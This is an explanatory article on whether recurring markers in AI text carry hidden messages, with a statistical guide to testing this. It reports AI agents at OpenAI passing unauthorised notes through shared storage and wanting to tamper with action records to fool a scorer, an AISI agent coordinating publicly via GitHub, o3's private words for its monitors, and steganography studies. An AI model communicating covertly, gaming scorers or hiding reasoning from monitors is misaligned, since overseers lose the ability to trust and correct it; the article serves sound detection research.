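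The investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They warn that its analysis may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were. We don't need that analysis to know that the messages existed, because they were still in the store when OpenAI copied it.

### Where the habit came from

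OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool, and OpenAI thinks the models carried the habit over to tasks without the tool. When OpenAI searched old training runs, it found rare cases in which an agent had written to shared storage, often just as a memory aid. Another agent found the text and inferred that other agents were present. Training then reinforced the behaviour. During one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data, rose sharply. Comparing these models with one trained without the collaboration tasks would test this explanation more directly.

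The explanation resembles how Salem and colleagues imagined hidden memory could develop. Here, though, training didn't also have to teach the model to read the signals, because every session can already read plain English.

The agents mostly turned to the board when they were stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

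Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) came across a smaller case the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. One agent posted public messages on GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Unlike in the OpenAI case, where information passed between sessions through shared storage, these agents used the public web.

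Hard tasks contributed here too, since a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access and switched off filters against misuse, and it says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Neither incident is strong evidence of how a chatbot would behave when helping someone with a recipe, since it would have no impossible task and usually no shared folder to write in.

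### Odd words in o3's reasoning

The notes at OpenAI and AISI were in ordinary language or standard file formats. A better candidate for a private code is the reasoning text of o3, which OpenAI released in 2025. That text includes strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A LessWrong discussion under the post *The unintelligibility is ours* cites a count in which "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as frequent in o3's reasoning as in web text.

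Some of o3's odd words have a meaning. In a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya followed the model through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. It rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator" at first, but over time it used them more, and increasingly to refer to whatever might be monitoring or grading it. "Redwood", as in Redwood Research, came to stand for almost anything to do with AI safety or testing.

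A reader who knows these usages can tell when the model is reasoning about oversight, so the words carry information. But the researchers worked out the meanings from context, after a lot of manual reading. Schoen compares the text to private shorthand that has changed over the years until nobody else can follow it. Such drift can happen without any plan to keep secrets, if training rewards good answers and nothing holds the reasoning to normal usage.

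The repeated strings look more like filler. In the LessWrong discussion, Schoen attributes them almost entirely to later safety training, because text from before that training has the shifted meanings without the heavy repetition. Another participant describes a passage where the model wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times before breaking out of the loop. A reader can predict the rest after the first copy or two, so the repeats add almost no information.

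Some newer models also mix non-Latin scripts into their English reasoning. In GPT-5.3-Codex, 0.55% of the reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, about 34 times the share in GPT-5. Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense in the surrounding English and were more common when the reasoning had started to loop.

o3's vocabulary could carry a message to later sessions only if it reached them, and a later session doesn't normally see an earlier one's reasoning. The most likely route is training. "Marinade" and "illusions" also appear in reasoning by GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and one participant guessed that OpenAI had trained these models on o3's reasoning. Another pointed out that all three may share a base model. Either way, the words could have spread as "goblin" did, without carrying any information about a particular session.

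The participants also disagreed about whether models can read the words. One observed that models seem confused by them in a prompt, which would make them poorly suited to serve as a code. Schoen rejected this as evidence because OpenAI's models handle reasoning and input as separate streams, so a word might work in one but not the other.

Word counts don't show whether the words affect the answer. A more direct test would be to delete or replace the words partway through the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Removing fifty copies of "illusions" would probably make little difference, while removing a sentence about "watchers" might change what the model does next. Even a large effect would show only that the words help the model within one session.

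### Ability without a tendency

Models can hide short messages that survive into a later session when researchers set them up to do so, although most attempts in the StegoMemory tests failed. *Covert Influence Between Language Models* also gives the sending model its hidden payload through a system prompt, so it measures what a deliberate sender could achieve rather than how often models try to send signals unasked.

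OpenAI's agents had little use for a hidden code, because each newcomer to the board had to understand what was written there at once. They also don't seem to have worried much about human readers. Many wanted to tamper with the records of their own actions, but in every case METR saw, they reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer.

That could change if developers penalise models for text that a monitor can read. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn on OpenAI's blog that training directly against suspicious reasoning may teach a model to avoid detection instead. Penalising readable notes in the same way would give a model its first practical reason to hide them.

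## How to test whether a recurring marker carries a message

A lozenge at the end of a paragraph is harder to interpret than the notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another, which anyone could read. The investigations of goblins, apostrophes and leaked PINs suggest how to test whether such a marker carries a message.

| Case | Who produced it | What it varied with | Who could read it | Route to a later session | Information carried | Evidence |
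|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins in ChatGPT | The model, from a habit learned in training | The Nerdy setting and the model version | Anyone | Training data | A little, about the Nerdy setting | OpenAI's audit of rewards and training data |
| Narrow spaces in ChatGPT | Probably the model, from training | The model version; nothing else known | Anyone with software that lists characters | None needed | None known | Unsettled; OpenAI denied that they were a watermark |
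| Apostrophe in Claude Code | Anthropic's software | The user's gateway and time zone | Anthropic, and anyone with the prompt and the code | None known; it went to Anthropic | At most 3 bits per prompt | The code, then an engineer's confirmation |
| Watermark in Claude's text | The sampler, using a secret key | Whether Claude generated the text | Anthropic and approved users of its detector | None known | Whether Claude was involved; nothing about the session, according to Anthropic | Anthropic's description, with no outside audit |
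| Eight-bit record | Models that had the code from a prompt or training | Business problems mentioned in this and earlier sessions | Sessions that knew the code | Pasting, which the researchers simulated | 8 bits per reply | Tests with random earlier records |
| PIN behind number lists | Qwen, despite instructions | The PIN in the system prompt | Anyone with Qwen's weights and roughly the right prompt | None; a separate program read the lists | At least 1.1 bits per list in the five-way test | Recovery of PINs not used to develop the method |
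| Love of owls in number lists | A teacher model | The teacher's preference | A student in training, usually from the same base model | Training data | Not measured | Comparison with students of a neutral teacher |
| Spirals and alchemical symbols | Models and users together | Mystical themes in the chat | Anyone, as ordinary symbols | Pasting and product memory | No hidden content shown | Users' posts explain the copying; the translation test lacked controls |
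| "zz" notes at OpenAI | AI agents | What an agent needed or had found | Any agent that listed the folder | Shared storage | As much as the readable message held | The stored messages and the agents' reasoning text |

A marker's appearance is a poor guide to what it carries. Nobody has shown that the rows of spirals hide anything, even though they look like a code, and the lists that revealed a PIN looked like ordinary random numbers. The strongest evidence came from people who could control the hidden state, as in the experiments with PINs and eight-bit records, or inspect the mechanism, as with the code in Claude Code and the reward behind the goblins. An ordinary user can do some of this too, but counting takes less effort and should come first.

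### Step 1: Measure the base rate

Suppose the lozenge appears in 5% of ordinary chats, and a user finds it in three of the last 20. If the chats are independent, the probability of finding it in three or more is

1 − 0.95²⁰ − 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ − 190 × 0.05² × 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.075,

or about 7.5%. That seems low enough to be suspicious. But the user didn't pick the lozenge before reading the chats, and a dagger or an unusual word would have attracted just as much attention. If there were 200 equally common markers that the user might have noticed, about 15 of them would appear in three or more chats by chance.

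One remedy is a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of any false alarm among the 200 markers below 5%, the user can divide 5% by 200 and accept only results with a probability below 0.025%. The lozenge would then have to appear in at least seven of the 20 chats. A simpler remedy is to choose the lozenge now and count how many of 20 new chats contain it. The old chats, which led the user to pick the lozenge, no longer count as evidence, so the 7.5% needs no correction.

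The base rate also needs measuring, with the same model and similar requests. A user who finds the lozenge in 5 of 100 comparison chats can't be sure the true rate is 5%, since anything from about 2% to 11% is plausible. At 11%, the chance of seeing it in three or more of 20 chats is about 38%, so that result would hardly be worth investigating.

Choosing what to count after seeing the text can produce much more impressive results than this. In 1994, *Statistical Science* published a paper by Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg about hidden words in the Hebrew text of Genesis, spelled out by evenly spaced letters, such as every fiftieth letter. The names of 32 famous rabbis who lived long after the book was written seemed to lie unusually close to the dates of their births or deaths. The paper put the probability of this happening by chance at 1 in 60,000, and a bestselling book made the "Bible code"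 famous.

McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues (1999), in *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle*, traced the result to choices the experiment had left open. Each rabbi had many names, nicknames and acronyms, often with several spellings, and the original list used fewer than half of them. Hebrew also has at least eight ways to write the day and month. Witztum's team used three, each of which did well on at least one of their two lists of rabbis, while the other five did poorly on both.

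To show how much these choices mattered, McKay and colleagues made their own list of names for the same rabbis, keeping 83 of the original names, dropping 20 and adding 29. With the new list, they found nothing unusual in Genesis, but in the opening of a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace* they got a result with an apparent probability of one in a million.

Without the four rabbis who contributed most, the original result also weakened from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30. McKay and colleagues didn't claim to know how the choices had come to favour the result. They pointed out that adjusting one part of an experiment can make other parts look adjusted too, even if nobody tried alternatives for those parts.

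Someone who counts lozenges has similar freedom. They could include the hollow diamond (◇), ignore lozenges in lists, or count only those at the end of a reply. Ten such yes-or-no choices allow 1,024 versions of the count. Even with no real effect, about 51 of them would be expected to pass a 5% test, so the user should write down one counting rule before collecting the new chats.

### Step 2: Change the hidden state of the sender

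A high count may show only that the model tends to produce lozenges. The sender test checks whether the marker depends on something that happened in the session.

For example, a user might suspect that a lozenge (◊, U+25CA) means the session contained an uploaded file. They prepare 200 sessions with the same request, model and settings, and shuffle 200 cards to decide which half will also get a file. A program then counts the replies that contain a lozenge.

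Shuffling matters because people normally upload files for a reason, so lozenges might have appeared more often in old chats with files only because those conversations were longer or more technical. Even in the experiment, a file could make the reply longer and give the lozenge more chances to appear. The user can check this by also comparing lozenges per paragraph, and should decide in advance which of the two counts will be the main result.

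A permutation test calculates how often the card shuffle that assigned the files would produce the observed difference by chance. Suppose four of eight sessions receive a file, and the lozenge appears in exactly those four. If the files had no effect on the lozenge, the same four replies would have contained it whichever sessions got the files. There are 70 ways to choose four sessions out of eight, and only one matches the four with lozenges, so the probability of this result by chance is 1 in 70, or 1.4%.

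With 200 sessions, a computer can shuffle the labels thousands of times instead of listing every possibility. If the lozenge appeared in 30 of the 100 replies with a file and 15 of the 100 without, about 2% of the shuffles would give a difference at least that large. An estimate of mutual information can't replace this test, because in small samples it is nearly always above zero by chance. For an unrelated marker in 20 sessions, it averages about 0.04 bits.

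Witztum's team also used a permutation test. They paired each rabbi's names with another rabbi's dates and checked how often a wrong pairing scored as well as the right one. But McKay and colleagues found that the right pairing supplied more combinations of names and dates than about 98% of the others, an advantage that had nothing to do with the text of Genesis. When shuffled cards assign files to sessions, by contrast, every assignment is equally likely.

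Bhardwaj and colleagues used a similar check on the classifiers that read the PIN from Qwen's internal activity. The best classifiers averaged roughly 80% accuracy across the four digits, where chance is 10%. Accuracy fell to 13.5% with shuffled labels and 4.2% with no password in the prompt. If accuracy with shuffled labels had been nearly as high as with the real ones, the classifiers would have been picking up something other than the PIN.

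A sender test covers only the state the user chose to vary. Lozenges that don't depend on uploaded files might still depend on the account, which the user could test by sending the same request from several accounts. Detecting small effects also takes large samples. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share of replies with lozenges, the user would need about 435 sessions in each group.

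### Step 3: Change what the receiver sees

A marker can depend on what the sender observes or does and still have no effect on any reader. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) calls this dependence positive signalling, and uses the term positive listening for when a message changes what the receiver does.

In one experiment, researchers trained pairs of small neural networks to play a simple game. In each round, both players saw a new table of rewards, exchanged symbols and then chose their moves. The symbols came to predict the sender's next move, as they would if the players were announcing their plans. But changing the symbol made almost no difference to what the other player did in 89% of the games with two possible moves and 99.9% of the games with eight.

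Lowe and colleagues then trained new pairs of players and replaced every symbol with a random one before it reached the other player. The players could no longer learn anything from each other's messages, yet the link between a sender's symbol and its next move was about as strong. In the smallest game, it was 0.198 on the researchers' scale with scrambled messages and 0.202 with real ones.

The link between symbol and move arose because each player chose both using the same internal layers, so the symbol reflected the move whether or not it informed anyone. When the researchers used separate networks for moves and symbols, the link almost disappeared. A language model also produces all its text with one network, so a lozenge could similarly reflect the state of a session.

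*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey of such experiments, also notes that an informative message does not guarantee communication, because the receiver may ignore it.

To test the receiver, the user puts the lozenge into the input of fresh sessions and looks for a change in behaviour. Half the sessions, again chosen at random, get a document with a lozenge at the end of a paragraph. The other half get the same document with a similar, equally rare symbol in the same place, such as a small hollow triangle. Whoever scores the results shouldn't know which version each session got.

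Replacing the lozenge with a control symbol is a better comparison than deleting it. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar input, so removing a message can disrupt the receiver even if the message contained no useful information. With a control symbol, both groups receive an odd symbol, and the only difference is which one.

Suppose the sessions can choose whether to check a calculation in the document. They do so in 62 of 100 cases with the lozenge and 50 of 100 with the triangle. The overall rate is 56%, so the standard error of the difference is

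√(0.56 × 0.44 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.070

and the difference, 0.12, is about 1.7 standard errors. If the symbol made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 9% of the time.

This result is inconclusive. The data fit anything from a drop of about 2 percentage points to a rise of about 26. If the true rates were 62% and 50%, the user would need about 270 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of a p-value below the usual 5% threshold. They should fix the number of sessions before starting a new test, because adding sessions until the p-value falls below 5% would produce false alarms far more than 5% of the time.

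An average can also hide a real response. Lowe and colleagues describe a player that reads an honest announcement perfectly and always chooses the best reply. Because the rewards change at random, the best reply is the first move in half the rounds and the second in the other half. Averaged over all rounds, the player's moves seem unrelated to the messages. Similarly, a lozenge might make a session more careful with code and less careful with prose, so the user should compare the two symbols separately for each task.

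The control also helps measure what the receiver has understood. In the experiments by Salem and colleagues, GPT-4o nearly always recommended the made-up cryptocurrency when the hidden record was complete, but often did so when the record was incomplete too. The first result alone would overstate how well GPT-4o read the record.

A model can respond clearly to the lozenge without decoding anything. A spiral, for example, might make a reply more mystical because the model associates spirals with mystical writing. To show that a message got through, the user has to combine the two tests. They give new sessions replies from sessions with and without an uploaded file, then check whether the new sessions' behavior fits the original state. If it no longer fits when the user randomly swaps the lozenges between replies, the lozenge was carrying the information.

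### Step 4: Close the possible routes

If a marker keeps returning, the user can test whether saved text is causing it. They can turn off memory and past-chat search, clear the custom instructions, disconnect stored files and apps, and repeat the same requests, then try again with a new account. If the marker disappears, they can restore these features one at a time to see which one brings it back.

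If a lozenge still appears in a new account with no access to earlier text, it can't have come from the user's old chats. The model's weights or the company's software must be enough to produce it. Memory in the original account might still change how often the lozenge appears, so this test doesn't rule out a channel there, but a channel is no longer needed to explain the symbol.

One or two chats without a lozenge are too few for this step. If the lozenge normally appears in 5% of chats, there is a 36% chance that 20 chats in a row contain none even if closing the routes changed nothing. It takes 59 chats to bring that chance below 5%.

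Testers also cannot easily confirm that a session starts empty. The software developer Willison (2025) sent GPT-5 the request "current date" through OpenAI's developer interface and got the right date back. When he added an instruction to speak French, the model answered in French and still gave the right date. OpenAI therefore seemed to be adding a hidden system prompt that developers could not replace with their own. If such a prompt contained a lozenge, or an instruction that led to one, separate users could see the same symbol without any text passing between their sessions.

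If pasted text affects a later session, the user can find out what carries the effect by changing the text before pasting it. The effect probably depends on invisible characters if it disappears when a program deletes them. It more likely depends on the text's meaning if it survives a thorough paraphrase.

### Step 5: Decode new text

People who suspect a code often propose a way to read it. Finding a message this way is weak evidence of a code, because a flexible enough method can find one in almost any text. Salem's second scheme, for example, could find one in ordinary financial advice.

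A proposed decoder should be tested on texts that its inventor hasn't seen. The inventor first writes down the decoding rule. Someone else then produces 20 new replies, each in a separate session, and tosses a coin to decide whether each session contains an uploaded file. The inventor sees only the replies and uses the rule to say which sessions had a file. Someone guessing has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right.

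The Bible code failed this kind of test. Persi Diaconis, a statistician at Harvard, asked Witztum's team for "a fresh experiment on fresh famous people". The team produced the second list of rabbis and based its published result on it. Diaconis later asked for a third list and didn't get one.

McKay and colleagues ran their own new experiments, asking Simcha Emanuel, a specialist in rabbinical history who hadn't seen the original names, to choose names for the same 32 rabbis. On the most favourable of the four measures, about 23% of the shuffled pairings did at least as well as the correct one. For 26 rabbis who had not been on either list, the figure was 40%. Percentages around these values would be typical if there were no hidden code.

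By contrast, the method that Bhardwaj and colleagues developed on practice PINs recovered new PINs nearly as often as the practice ones. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 61%, but even 35% is 3,500 times the 0.01% expected from guessing.

Successfully decoding a marker is better evidence that it carries a message than finding an unusual pattern in the text. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026), a study of models trained to leak secrets, calls recovery of the hidden content direct evidence that information has flowed, while statistical tests give only indirect evidence of interference.

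### Step 6: Look for code, records or a key

Experiments on the text alone can show that a marker depends on a hidden state, but often not why. Finding the cause requires evidence from the system that produced the text, such as the code in Claude Code or the training records that OpenAI used to trace the goblins.

The decisive evidence for a statistical watermark is the secret key or access to a detector that uses it. However, only an audit of the sampler could rule out an account number hidden in the text.

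Other identifiers are easier to check. According to Revolgy's *Claude’s hidden AI watermark*, image files from Claude carry a signed record of their origin that follows an open standard also used by camera makers. The record is in the file's metadata, where a reader can inspect it.

Most users have no access to training records or company servers, but they can read their own custom instructions and saved memories, list the characters in a suspicious reply, and check the software that runs on their computer. A forgotten instruction to "end each section with ◊" would explain the marker and make the remaining experiments unnecessary.

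### Why asking the model settles little

Asking the chatbot what the lozenge means can't replace these steps, because it may not have the information to answer. Willison complained in October 2025 about "how bad LLM tools are at answering questions about themselves", and noted that a model's training data is older than the latest version of the tool built around it. The model also doesn't run the software that edits its prompt or picks its words.

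A model's reports about influences inside its own network may be inaccurate. When Bhardwaj and colleagues told Qwen not to let the PIN affect its numbers, its lists still revealed the PIN. The researchers didn't ask Qwen whether it had followed the instruction, but a "yes" would have been wrong even if sincere.

The wording of a question can also influence the answer. Someone who asks, "What are you trying to tell me with this symbol?" suggests that there is a message, and a chatbot trying to be helpful may invent one. Lopez's hint that her message was meant for an AI may have had this effect in the translation test.

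A user can check how much evidence a model's answer about a marker provides by asking the same question about a control symbol. Suppose a model calls the lozenge a secret signal in 70 of 100 sessions, and a randomly chosen triangle a secret signal in 68 of 100. The two rates are nearly equal, so the answers provide almost no evidence about the lozenge. A denial needs the same check, because a model that denies everything would also deny a real signal.

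The model's answer can still be a useful suggestion. If the answer is that a lozenge marks unfinished work, the user can test that rule on new replies in step 5. The reasoning text from OpenAI's agents was much better evidence than such an answer, because the agents wrote it while deciding what to do.

### Why a failed search can't rule out a channel

A search can fail because there is no channel or because the search wasn't good enough. Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried to recover six PINs from lists by OLMo, another model, and got none. But OLMo had leaked information in the easier test with only seven possibilities, so its lists did carry information, just too little for the harder search.

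A receiver may also respond only to a rare combination of markers. Salem's time bomb needed all eight bits of the record to be set. An investigator who knew the code but not the trigger would have only about a 32% chance of finding it in 100 random attempts. Someone who didn't know which characters to use would probably never find it.

Some methods are even harder for an outsider to detect, and Zamir's is practically undetectable without the key. Westphal and colleagues found that common measures of how much a model's output had changed could stay within the normal range for fine-tuning even when the model was leaking a secret. Their classifiers recovered the secret more easily from the internal activity of the leaking models than from that of the original models, but this method requires access to the weights.

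A negative result can still rule out large effects. If a receiver test had 1,000 sessions in each group, and half of each group checked the calculation, the lozenge probably changed the rate by no more than about 4 percentage points in either direction. This result applies only to that symbol and task, so a faint pattern in word choice would need a separate test.

How much a positive result should change anyone's mind depends on how plausible a channel was beforehand. Suppose a user puts the odds that an unexplained lozenge carries a message to later sessions at 1 to 10,000. Then a test produces evidence that would be 20 times as likely with a channel as without one. The new odds are

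(1 / 10,000) × 20 = 1 / 500,

which is a probability of about 0.2%. The evidence is strong, but a channel remains very unlikely because it started out so improbable.

A result that would occur 5% of the time by chance may be much less than 20 times as likely if there is a channel. In the receiver test, the results of 62 and 50 out of 100 are only about 4.3 times as likely under the best-fitting explanation as under no effect. That test alone would therefore raise the odds of a channel from 1 in 10,000 to at most about 1 in 2,300.

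Repeated tests can overcome such odds if they are independent. Three results that are each 20 times as likely if a channel exists as if it doesn't would raise the probability of a channel to about 44%, and a fourth would raise it to about 94%. If all four results come from the same flawed counting rule, though, the last three add little to the first.

The starting odds are a judgement, and they should differ between explanations. Companies have already put identifiers in text, so a user might reasonably give a company's identifier odds of 1 to 20. Evidence that is 20 times as likely with an identifier as without one would then raise the probability to 50%. A message that one session invents for another needs much stronger evidence, because both sessions must share a code and the text must get from one to the other.
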